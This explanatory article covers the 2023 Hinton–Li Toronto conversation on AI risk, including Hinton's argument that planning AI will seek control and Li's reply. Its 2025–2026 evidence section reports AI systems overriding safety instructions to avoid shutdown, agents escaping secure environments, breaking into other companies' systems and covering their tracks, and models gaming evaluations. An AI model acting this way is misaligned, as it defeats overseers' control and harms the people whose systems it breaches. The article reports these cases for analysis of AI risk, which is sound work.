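# Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li's 2023 Toronto conversation on AI risk

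## The two scientists and the event of October 2023

On 4 October 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li spoke together in public for the first time, at an event in Toronto that the venture capital firm Radical Ventures organised and the University of Toronto hosted. Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto, had spent decades on neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's AI. Li, a professor at Stanford University, had built the collection of labelled photographs used in the first famous success of neural networks, in 2012. They discussed that shared history and then the dangers of AI, about which they disagreed. Hinton's chief worry was that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it, a danger he called the existential risk and Li called "extinction". She thought that more of the effort should go to nearer harms, which she called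 "catastrophic": AI weapons, disinformation, lost jobs, and computing power in too few hands.

### Neural networks and the ImageNet contest

A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. It consists of simple units in layers, a loose imitation of brain cells. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer below, multiplies each one by a number (its weight) and adds up the results. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote out the sum for a unit with three inputs:

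x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

The f(z) terms are the outputs of the three lower units, and the w's are the weights. The unit then sends its own output, f(x), to the layer above. The function f can be very simple. In their network, a unit's output was x if x was above zero, and zero otherwise.

The weights, or parameters, hold everything the network has learned. They start out random, so its first guesses are worthless. During training, the network takes in a photograph and computes, layer by layer, a probability for every possible label. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label, then works back through the layers to compute the small change to each weight that would have made the correct label more likely. The list of these changes is the gradient. The program adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats the process with the next few pictures.

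Researchers had known this method for decades, but Li thought it lacked enough examples. She told the story on stage, as recorded in Coconote's machine-made transcript, *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*. In 2007, in her first year as an assistant professor at Princeton, she set out to collect labelled pictures of nearly everything that has a name. A senior colleague who would be judging her for tenure kindly advised her not to. She found no funding, and nobody in machine learning wanted to join. After three years she and her students had ImageNet, which she put at 15 million images in 22,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact count as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Hinton recalled that a data set his group had made in Toronto at about the same time held 60,000 images in ten categories, "and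 it was a lot of work".

Hardly anyone noticed ImageNet at first, so in 2010 Li's group turned it into a yearly contest. The contest used a smaller set of just over a million images in 1,000 categories, because the full collection would not fit on a hard drive of the time. Entrants trained their programs on the labelled images, then ran them on new ones whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per image, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

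Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever thought the Toronto lab could win the ImageNet competition. A fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, was not interested, but he gave in after Sutskever shrank and prepared all the images for him. Hinton expected computer vision researchers to respond to a win by calling ImageNet a poor data set, so he telephoned Jitendra Malik, one of the most prominent of them, to get him to agree beforehand that a win would count. The network had 60 million weights, and Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics chips for about a week.

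The Toronto entry won by a larger margin than any previous winner. Russakovsky and colleagues list its error rate as 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up and 25.8% for the previous year's winner. The speakers in 2023 remembered the figure as 15.3%, which is also correct because it belongs to a second version that the same team trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Li had not planned to attend the results workshop in Florence, but she bought a ticket when her students told her the numbers, and arrived to hear people attack her data set. Hinton stayed at home and sent Krizhevsky. Hinton said that nearly all the leading critics of neural networks changed their minds within about a year, which he thought was how scientists ought to behave.

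The winning error rate kept falling. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts it at 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained human. On stage, Hinton and Li settled on 3 to 3.5% for humans and thought machines had passed them in 2016, but both recollections are slightly off. The contest's main event ended in 2017 because it had done its job, according to the textbook, or because the money ran out, according to Li.

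### How each came to speak about risk

Hinton studied psychology as an undergraduate, by his own account not very well, and concluded that nobody would understand the mind without first understanding the brain. He wanted working models of it. According to the University of Toronto's *Visionary Thinkers Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he earned a doctorate in AI from Edinburgh in 1978 and taught at Carnegie Mellon for five years before moving to Toronto. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he worked at Google for the next ten years. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

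Li moved from China to New Jersey with her parents at 15, speaking no English, and worked in laundries and restaurants. She got into Princeton to study physics, and all she knew about the place was that Einstein had been there. Her doctorate at Caltech combined neuroscience and AI. Hinton used to visit her supervisor's lab, so the two had met years before the contest brought their work together.

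Li was the first of the two to turn to AI's effects on society. She was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, Google's computing-services arm, from January 2017 to September 2018, during a sabbatical from Stanford, according to *Radical Ventures adds AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li as scientific partner* (Hemmadi, 2023). She said in Toronto that while she was there she began to see problems of bias and privacy, and the first signs of machine-made disinformation. Then came the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the personal data of some 87 million Facebook users and used it to target American voters. Li grew "personally anxious". She decided that the only reason to return to Stanford would be to found an institute for human-centred AI, and she did both. By human-centred AI she means building and governing the technology so that it assists people and protects their dignity and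 their power to decide. The idea behind it, as she said when she joined Radical, is that "machine values are simply human values".

The institute was about four years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had already opened a centre to study what Stanford researchers named foundation models, very large networks that a developer trains once on broad data and that people can then use for many tasks. Li was awed by how much sheer quantity of data had achieved, and relieved that the conversation with policymakers had already started. In June 2023 she met President Biden in San Francisco, a meeting she described in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden’s AI Meeting* on Radical's blog. In August she joined the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General.

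Hinton changed his mind about AI risk late and quickly. For years he had considered machines that might outdo people a distant question for philosophers. In May 2023, the week his departure from Google became public, he told Brindle in *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for Radical's blog, that his own research had changed his view. He had been trying to train networks on low-power analogue hardware, which is closer to how a brain works, but the method did much worse than the standard one when he scaled it up. At about the same time, he saw what PaLM and GPT-4, large language models from Google and OpenAI, could do. For fifty years he had assumed that making artificial networks more like brains would make them better. Now he suspected that digital networks might already be better than brains. He did not ask for a halt to development, which he called completely unrealistic. He wanted as much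 work on preventing bad outcomes as on the technology itself, and admitted that he had no good advice on how to prevent an AI takeover.

Hinton said on stage that he left Google because he was "old and tired and wanted to retire and watch Netflix", and that retirement happened to let him speak without worrying how Google would respond. He had interrupted Jacobs, the moderator, who was repeating what Hinton called "the media story", that he left in order to warn about AI. Brindle's introduction had given the same account, as had the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li to discuss ethical AI development* (2023), the notice that announced the event. Hinton's correction makes him less of a whistleblower but doesn't change his warnings.

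Later that May, Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside work against pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May and lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Hinton's name is first on the list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and Li's is not among the leading names. Those names do include Erik Brynjolfsson, who was a senior fellow at Li's institute, so Stanford's human-centred camp had no shared position against signing. An absent name is weak evidence of Li's views, since the organisers may never have asked her to sign. Her reply to Hinton in October is much better evidence of what she thought.

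### The event and its sponsors

The conversation took place at the MaRS Discovery District, a complex of laboratories and offices in central Toronto. Meric Gertler, the university's president, opened it, and Jordan Jacobs, managing partner and co-founder of Radical Ventures, moderated. The partners were two Canadian research institutes, the Vector Institute and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, and Li's institute at Stanford. A speaker on stage estimated that about 300 people were in the room and 6,000 were watching online. There were watch parties at both universities.

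The University of Toronto's *Radical Ventures* (2023), the statistics department's notice for one of those watch parties, dates the talk to 27 September, but everything else points to 4 October. The university was still announcing the talk as a coming event on 2 October, and both Stanford HAI's *Simulcast* (2023) and the one news agency report give the date as the 4th. The department had probably posted an earlier plan and never updated it.

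The talk opened the third year of the Radical AI Founders Masterclass, a four-week course for AI researchers who want to start companies. This was a slightly unusual setting for a debate about the end of humanity, and the organisers advertised it in different ways. The registration page, Radical AI Founders' *Livestream*, described a conversation on ethics and AI's effects on society, while Stanford's notice offered guidance from two people with experience of "building tech-first startups and scaleups". The event began with a good deal of history, followed by the argument about risk and then questions, several of them about careers and how to build a company responsibly.

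Both guests had financial ties to the host, Radical Ventures. Hinton was an investor in Radical and had founded the Vector Institute with Jacobs and others. Li had become Radical's scientific partner in February 2023, and she wrote in *Why I Joined Radical Ventures* that she had also invested in its latest fund and in companies it backed. Jacobs mentioned both ties on stage only in his closing thanks, when he called Li "a partner" and Hinton "an investor". The ties do little to explain the disagreement, because both guests had invested in Radical. If anything, Hinton was arguing against his own financial interest. The ties matter more for how people heard about the event afterwards, since the organisers wrote most of the available accounts.

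### The record and the coverage

The primary record is the video, which Radical also reissued as a 98-minute podcast in October 2024. Coconote's transcript is useful for searching, but it has no speaker labels and many errors, such as "Persepolis, New Jersey" for Parsippany, where Li arrived. The speakers address each other by name for most of the exchange over risk, so there is little doubt about who said what.

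The organisers published two written accounts. In the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI*, Chris Sorensen reported that Hinton had been warning of an existential threat and that Li saw serious risks but was hopeful. He left out Li's direct reply to Hinton on extinction, and instead included the view of a computer science professor at a watch party, who saw no opposition between those who make the technology and those who want to regulate it. Radical Ventures gave its newsletter readers a similar account, in which Hinton was cautious, Li had "a sense of optimism" and participants went home optimistic. The blurb for the recording, which Kim (2024) reposted in *Responsible AI development*, goes further and states that Li "agrees with Hinton on the threat". She did agree with him about weapons and disinformation, but on extinction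 she granted only that people should be thinking about it, and she wanted academics and think tanks to do so.

The only independent coverage seems to have been one story by the Canadian Press, the national news agency, which CP24 published as *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023) and the Ottawa Business Journal also ran. It is the best of the written accounts on Hinton and gives his argument about AI seeking control in his own words. It is less reliable on Li. The reporter presented her remark that "we've got so many catastrophic risks and we need to get on this" as something she realised after Cambridge Analytica, but she said it much later in the conversation, at the end of her answer to Hinton about weapons, disinformation, jobs and the shortage of computing power in universities. For an opposing view to Hinton's, the reporter cited Aidan Gomez, chief executive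 of the AI company Cohere, one of Radical's investments. Gomez had published a blog post that day calling existential fear a distraction. The reporter left out the objection Li made to Hinton directly at Radical's own event.

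## Hinton's argument that AI could take control, and Li's reply

Hinton argued that AI may become much smarter than people because copies of one digital network can pool what they learn, which people cannot do. He said that any system able to plan will find that more control helps it achieve almost any goal. People could not stop a much smarter system that wanted control, so in his view they must find a way to build it so that it never wants control. Li accepted his point about learning and focused her reply on everything that would have to happen before a clever program could end humanity.

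### How copies of a model share what they learn

Developers train a large model by running thousands of copies at once. Each copy processes different text and computes a gradient. The copies then combine their gradients and all make the same change to their weights, so each one also learns from the text the others processed. In Coconote's transcript, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who each read a different book and afterwards all know what is in all 10,000.

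People have to use language instead. One person produces a sentence, and the other works out what to change in their own brain so that they might have said it ("if you trust me", Hinton added). He likened this to distillation, in which developers train one network to imitate the outputs of another. They need distillation when two networks have different designs because, as with brains, the weights of one are no use to the other. Hinton had explained to Brindle that copies can share weights only on digital hardware, where each computes exactly the same thing. They can't do so on the analogue hardware he had been experimenting with, because what a network learns there depends on the quirks of one particular device.

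Hinton put a sentence at a few hundred bits and a large model at a trillion weights. If the gradient has one 16-bit number for each weight, a single exchange comes to

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

At 300 bits per sentence, that is about 53 billion sentences. Someone who spoke one every five seconds without sleeping would need more than 8,000 years.

These numbers overstate the gap, because bits sent are a poor measure of knowledge gained. A page of 3,000 characters takes up about 24,000 bits. A trillion-weight model computes a gradient of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits from that page, but the gradient cannot contain more information about the world than the page did. The rest of the gradient follows from the current weights, which every copy already has.

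Engineers have exploited this redundancy for years. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, 2017) found that 99.9% of the gradient data exchanged in training was redundant, and cut one image network's gradient from 97 megabytes to 0.35 without losing accuracy. A newer method, DiLoCo, lets the copies train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), researchers have used it on models with up to 10 billion weights and reduced communication by a factor of up to 500. Models whose copies synchronise rarely do predict text slightly less well. In the experiments for *AutoLoCo* (2026), two such methods had error scores of 2.78 and 2.80, compared with 2.72 when the copies shared gradients at every step.

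A network can also memorise only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight in models of up to 1.5 billion weights. If the figure also holds for a trillion weights, the network can memorise 3.6 × 10¹² bits, less than a quarter of what a single uncompressed exchange transmits. A sentence can teach far more than its length suggests, because the listener already knows so much. For example, someone who hears that a bridge is closed can replan a whole journey.

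Hinton's conclusion doesn't depend on the enormous number, however. Pooling let chatbots learn from thousands of times more data than any person could see, which would be just as impressive if the copies had exchanged very little. He said that when he realised this, he thought "we're history". Li agreed "at the technology level" but was less negative about what followed.

### Whether the models understand

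Reading more makes a system smarter only if it can apply what it has read to new problems. Hinton thought large models could. Cognitive scientists used to object that a network needs thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from a few. Hinton thought they had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that starts from random weights. Like the undergraduate, a foundation model already has a lot of experience, and it too can learn a new task from a few examples.

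Hinton also had some puzzles, including one about painting a house. He had got it from Hector Levesque, a former Toronto colleague whose beliefs about AI were nearly the opposite of his own, and made it harder. The rooms are white, yellow or blue, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years. What should the owner do, and why? GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed white paint and the yellow ones would fade by themselves.

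This convinced Hinton, but the result was fragile. Someone complained to him that the puzzle had not worked, but they had written "change" where he had written "fade". Hinton argued that paint which fades stays faded, while paint which changes might change back. His defence is ingenious, but few people would worry about the paint changing back. A program that had only learned patterns of wording would also fail when the verb was swapped.

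In another puzzle, Sally has three brothers, and each of them has two sisters. How many sisters does Sally have? The answer is one, because Sally is one of the two. Hinton said that most chatbots got this wrong but GPT-4 got it right, and that an interviewer in Las Vegas had answered six. He could not see how anything could get it right without some reasoning. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports tests of leading models on similar puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved one correctly line by line, but models often failed to find the general rule (if a girl has M sisters, her brother has M + 1). Models no longer fail in this way. The journalist Le Poidevin reported that a panel of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly found in 2026 that AI already reasons at expert level in mathematics and science.

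The Othello experiment is better evidence than either puzzle, because the researchers looked inside the network. In the transcript Hinton credits it to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, but a Harvard-led group did the original work. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, written as lists of squares. The training data included no boards or rules. The model learned to continue games with legal moves, and made illegal ones only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorized the games, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which is a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, so memorization could not explain the result.

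They then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when it was used on an untrained network. They then altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board, which showed that it had been using something like a board.

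In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models and a different method, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. The models were much worse at predicting further ahead. On games between real players, 3% to 14% of moves were illegal when a model had to produce one move, and 22% to 37% were illegal when it had to produce two in a row.

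Some evidence also counts against Hinton. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network uses its picture of the world when it learns something new. They trained one on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. Then they gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each set of solar systems. In Othello, their networks relied more on the list of legal next moves than on the board itself. Sorensen (2023), in *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*, reports that audience members at a lecture Hinton gave in Toronto in autumn 2023 asked whether AI could have come up with the law of gravity. The network trained on orbits could not,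 but it was trained only on orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about the far broader models of 2026.

Jacobs, the moderator, had asked both speakers whether machines now have understanding and intelligence. Hinton said yes. He accepted the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's, and remarked that people "only started rejecting the Turing test when we passed it". The transcript has a "No" after his "Yes" but doesn't name the speaker, so it cannot safely be attributed to Li. When Jacobs gave her another chance to answer, she talked about the need for better benchmarks.

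Hinton's argument about control does not depend on whether an AI system understands its plans, because a system that plans effectively could be dangerous either way.

### From subgoals to control

A subgoal is something a system aims at because it helps with a goal it already has. Hinton's example was a trip to Europe, which requires first getting to the airport. He thought people would inevitably give intelligent systems the ability to form subgoals, since the systems could not do much without it. One obvious subgoal for all of them would then be to gain power. Hinton said, "if you want to get anything done, get more power", a remark the Ottawa Business Journal also printed. Philosophers had been making this argument for years under the name of instrumental convergence.

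Hinton argued that a system much more intelligent than people would get control if it wanted it, so people have to prevent this earlier, when they decide what the system will want. He saw some hope because AI did not evolve by competing for survival, so it need not be nasty and is "however we make them". He added that AI is immortal, since anyone who has stored the weights can run them again on other hardware, and that a being with no fear of death might be nicer. He passed on Elon Musk's belief that AI would keep people around because they make the world more interesting, but called it a very thin thread to hang the future from. He had no method to offer in 2023, though he later proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts.

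Hinton cautioned that his argument contained "a lot of hypotheses", that this was "a time of huge uncertainty", and that nobody should take anything he said too seriously.

The weakest of these hypotheses is that a planner will always seek more control. A traveller who wants to reach Europe has to get to the airport, but does not try to buy it. Owning the airport might make the journey easier, but acquiring it would take much longer than the journey and upset a lot of people. Seeking control makes sense only when the benefit outweighs the effort and trouble involved, and it usually doesn't for a system of modest ability with a small, well-defined job. Control is more likely to be worth seeking if the goal has no natural end, such as making as much money as possible, or if the system is capable enough to gain control easily. So the argument is weak for an assistant that books flights, but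 much stronger for the superintelligence Hinton had in mind.

How developers train these systems also matters. A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it no obvious goals of its own. Developers then train it on tasks and reward success. If taking more access than it was given makes success more likely, this training will reinforce that behaviour unless the developers notice and penalise it. They can also reward a model for leaving decisions to people. Hinton's hope that AI will be however we make it depends on developers being able to shape its behaviour in this way, and is hard to reconcile with his claim that anything able to form subgoals will seek control. He has shown a tendency that somebody needs to counteract, which is enough to support his practical conclusion but not to show that AI will "inevitably" seek control.

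Hinton may also have described the danger too narrowly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. On that view, an AI could cause this loss of control without seeking power.

### Li's reply

Li separated extinction from the nearer harms on Hinton's list, which she called catastrophic and "much more real". She described extinction as, "with all due respect, a really interesting thought process" for academia and think tanks to work on. She felt responsible for making sure that people in AI did not exaggerate, especially to policymakers.

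Hinton interrupted to say that he had also thought for many years that the danger was a long way off and that it was great to have philosophers and academics working on it. He now considered it much more "original", according to the transcript, though he very probably said "urgent". Li allowed that it might be, but said that "humans are in this messy process", not just machines.

Li compared AI with nuclear weapons, while granting that they are a much narrower technology. Someone who knows the theory of fission still needs uranium or plutonium, systems engineering and skilled people to build a bomb, and society can step in at each of these points. She argued that if AI were heading towards danger, people would put up guardrails and work together, and would have "more than a fighting chance". She did not want anyone to imagine robot overlords arriving tomorrow, but she did not disagree that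 people needed to think about the risk. Hinton soon agreed with her "completely" that the other dangers were more urgent.

Li did not say which step of Hinton's argument was false. She had already accepted that networks share knowledge better than people do, and she did not dispute that they would form subgoals. She disagreed with his claim that people could not stop a system that tried to take control, because she believed in institutions. Hinton would presumably answer that guardrails have only ever had to constrain things less intelligent than the people who built them. Her warning about hyperbole does not settle whether the danger is real, since policymakers can hear exaggerated accounts of a real danger, and even a sober account can be alarming.

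The nuclear comparison works for training AI models but fails for the finished weights. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and a small group of experts, all of which are scarce, and a data centre is hard to hide. But a trillion finished weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Uranium is heavy and difficult to enrich, and a government that hands some over no longer has it, whereas a file can be in a thousand places by the end of the day, and nobody can recall it. Running the copies takes hardware, but much less than training. Two terabytes would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, the kind Li was asking companies to donate to universities.

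Li has since used the comparison again, when discussing whether developers should publish their models' weights. In remarks reported by R&D World, she pointed out that scientists publish nuclear physics openly while governments tightly control fissile material. This version is better because it raises the question of what AI's equivalent of fissile material is. If it is the chips, governments can control it, but if it is the weights, each open release gives some of it away.

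History is also less comforting than Li suggested. The United States overcame every obstacle she listed in about three years, once its government had decided to pay for a bomb. Scarce materials later slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did treaties and inspections, which frightened people demanded. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, draws that lesson in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), which reports his call for guardrails on AI similar to nuclear arms controls. The people in Li's messy process can also make matters worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a deliberate human decision to release highly autonomous systems as one route to losing control.

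### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI has improved quickly since the Toronto event. According to Le Poidevin, the UN panel estimated in 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, and that systems might come to complete work that takes people days or weeks. Hinton's expectation that models would keep getting much more capable has held up well, though the trend does not show that AI is becoming smarter than people at everything or that pooled gradients explain the improvement.

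Whether AI systems seek control is harder to measure, because a system may be able to take control without being inclined to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* asks researchers to assess what a system could do to undermine human control, how often it does so, and why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control permanently, though they were getting better at working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which makes good test results less reassuring than they used to be.

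Laboratory experiments had already produced some of the behaviour that Hinton predicted. The UN panel's preliminary report noted that AI systems had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down, according to Rudaw. It also said there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions. Experimenters design these tests to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show what models can do more than what they usually do.

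*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that this happened outside an experiment in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and broke into other companies' systems. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. OpenAI published its own account of the breach. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) described agents that had received a seemingly harmless task, set dangerous subgoals of their own and tried to cover their tracks.

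This is the best evidence so far for Hinton's argument about subgoals. Nobody had asked the agents to break into anything, yet they took access that nobody had given them. This falls well short of showing a general desire for power, since an agent can take only what its task seems to require. People stopped these agents, but the agents were not much smarter than people, so the incident did not test his claim that people could not stop a much smarter system.

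The UN panel came to a similarly mixed judgement in September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio, its co-chair, as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. It also gave a more ordinary explanation, that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which supports Li's view that humans are always part of the process. The panel's work fits less well with her 2023 view that the problem was one for academia and think tanks, since it published its findings as world leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly.

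## Nearer-term harms, university computing and where to regulate

In Toronto, Hinton listed several other dangers before he discussed extinction, and insisted that they were quite different problems. He said AI could take away more jobs than it created and fill the news with fakes, and that defence departments would build "battle robots". Li grouped these dangers as "catastrophic" and kept extinction separate. Someone on stage, very probably Hinton, added that he had forgotten to mention discrimination and bias.

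Hinton and Li agreed about almost all of the catastrophic risks. Hinton accepted that these were more urgent than extinction and added that "2024 is very urgent". Coconote's transcript is missing the start of that sentence, but he almost certainly meant the 2024 elections, which Li had just mentioned. He still held this view two years later, when he told Zhao (2025) that the risks from people misusing AI were "more urgent" than the risk of AI taking over.

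Hinton thought extinction was further off than a faked election video, but he wanted researchers to start working on it immediately, which makes sense if a solution might take decades to find. Li wanted the smartest people working on catastrophic risks, "the more the merrier". They disagreed about how soon extinction needed practical work, but largely agreed that the nearer harms mattered.

### Disinformation and the 2024 elections

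Li expected everyone to be watching how AI would affect the American election. She wanted new policy on social media and more work on digital authentication, which gives a picture or video a verifiable record of where it came from and who has edited it. This helps honest publishers prove that their material is real, but it is less useful against fakes because many genuine pictures have no such record either.

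AI fakes were used in the 2024 elections, but fewer were effective than many people had expected. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The federal communications regulator fined the political consultant who had commissioned the call $6 million. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election and 11 during the French and European elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result.

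The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a photograph. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that lies had never been in short supply. People mostly accept false stories that suit what they already believe, and a crude fake is good enough for that.

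Both speakers therefore seem to have overestimated the danger for 2024. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers can only count fakes that somebody noticed. They could easily miss a chatbot that persuades people one at a time in private, and the models of 2026 are far better at conversation than those of 2024.

### Weapons

Hinton expected no rules on AI weapons until armies had used them. He said nobody would stop the big defence departments and it was "going to be horrible". He thought that after a few wars there might be something like the Geneva Conventions, as there had been for chemical weapons. (Governments agreed to ban the use of poison gas in 1925, after armies had used it on a huge scale in the First World War.) Li wanted to act sooner, and called for international partnership and "potential treaties".

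So far Hinton has been right about the order of events. Drones and autonomous weapons have spread in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and there is still no treaty. The main place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. Its members met in Geneva for five days in November 2026, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how they failed to reach agreement. Løvold favours a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but it is detailed. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any government can block a decision.

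The majority kept weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed members to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to American and Russian opposition, and KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the talks were extended by two years.

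Hinton's comparison with chemical weapons may have been too hopeful. Gas could blow back over the army that released it, and soldiers soon had masks, so generals lost fairly little by giving it up. Cheap drones that find their own targets are much more useful, so governments have more reason to keep them even after seeing the harm they do.

A week after the Geneva meeting, Li told the writer Walter Isaacson on a podcast that it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that the military would not use AI. People had fought with every tool from stones to aeroplanes, she said, and "I believe it will be using AI". Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, presented this as a change of position. In 2018, while at Google Cloud, Li had said that it was deeply against her principles to work on any project she thought would weaponise AI.

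Li's position changed less than the headline suggests. Gioino also reported that she had supported Google's 2018 contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and had urged colleagues in internal emails to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement. Expecting armies to use AI is also consistent with wanting a treaty, since a treaty on weapons nobody was going to use would be pointless. But she was less definite than in Toronto, and would not choose when Isaacson asked whether the greater danger lay in military use of AI or in technology companies refusing to help with national security.

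### Jobs

Hinton feared "a whole underclass of unemployed people" who would not share in the gains as AI made the economy more productive. He did not think a basic income would be enough, because many people, "including academics", want a job so that they can feel they are doing something important. Li also thought dignity was central, but she was more hopeful. She thought that if people managed the change well, they could move from a "labor economy" to a "dignity economy", in which machines did the grinding work and people earned their living from passion and expertise. Her example was a friend, a doctor at Stanford Hospital, who had more time for patients because a tool built on GPT summarised medical records for him.

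The same AI tool could lead to more care or fewer jobs. Suppose 100 nurses each spend a fifth of their time on paperwork, and AI takes over all of it. The hospital can then give its patients 25% more nursing, or provide the same amount as before with 80 nurses. Li's dignity economy depends on employers choosing the first option, or on governments giving them a reason to. She said little in Toronto about how to make that happen.

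Mass unemployment had not arrived by 2026. In *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, Buntz (2026) reported a Gallup survey from the first quarter of the year that asked unemployed Americans who had been laid off why they had lost their jobs. Only 1% named AI or automation, while 15% named restructuring and 11% budget cuts. But workers had become more worried. Among nearly 24,000 employed adults, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely that automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years, up from 14% in 2023.

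The 1% is probably too low. Laid-off workers may never learn that AI was the reason they lost their jobs, and the survey leaves out graduates whom companies never hired because software could do the work. Employers, however, can overstate AI's role. When Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, laid off about 4,000 people in February 2026, he attributed the cuts to AI tools. But Block had roughly tripled its staff since 2019 and had already made cuts in 2024 and 2025, so AI may have been partly a respectable excuse.

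Hinton said in August 2026 that paralegal work was "more or less disappearing". The American government's forecasters expect the number of paralegals to stay flat until 2034, partly because of AI. That would be bad for people training for the job, but the job would not be disappearing. Hinton had a better argument about where displaced workers would go. When mechanical diggers replaced men with shovels, manual workers could move into offices. If AI can also do routine intellectual work, it is hard to say where office workers could move. Li replied that every job she could think of consisted of many tasks, and that a nurse would welcome help with charts and drug orders. This is a good reason to expect jobs to change before they vanish, but the mix of tasks protects workers only as long as each job still contains enough that AI can't do more cheaply.

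### Computing power for universities

Li added a danger that Hinton had not mentioned, universities' lack of computing power. She said that no university in the United States could train a ChatGPT, and that all of them together probably couldn't either. Universities held unique data for work on cancer, climate and law, but only companies could afford to build the models. She thought this would fail "an entire generation" and leave power dangerously unbalanced.

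Her claim depends on which ChatGPT she meant. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended, took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The University of Florida had owned a machine with 1,120 of Nvidia's A100 chips since 2021. Each can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. The time needed is then

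3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1,120 × 0.4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.2 million seconds

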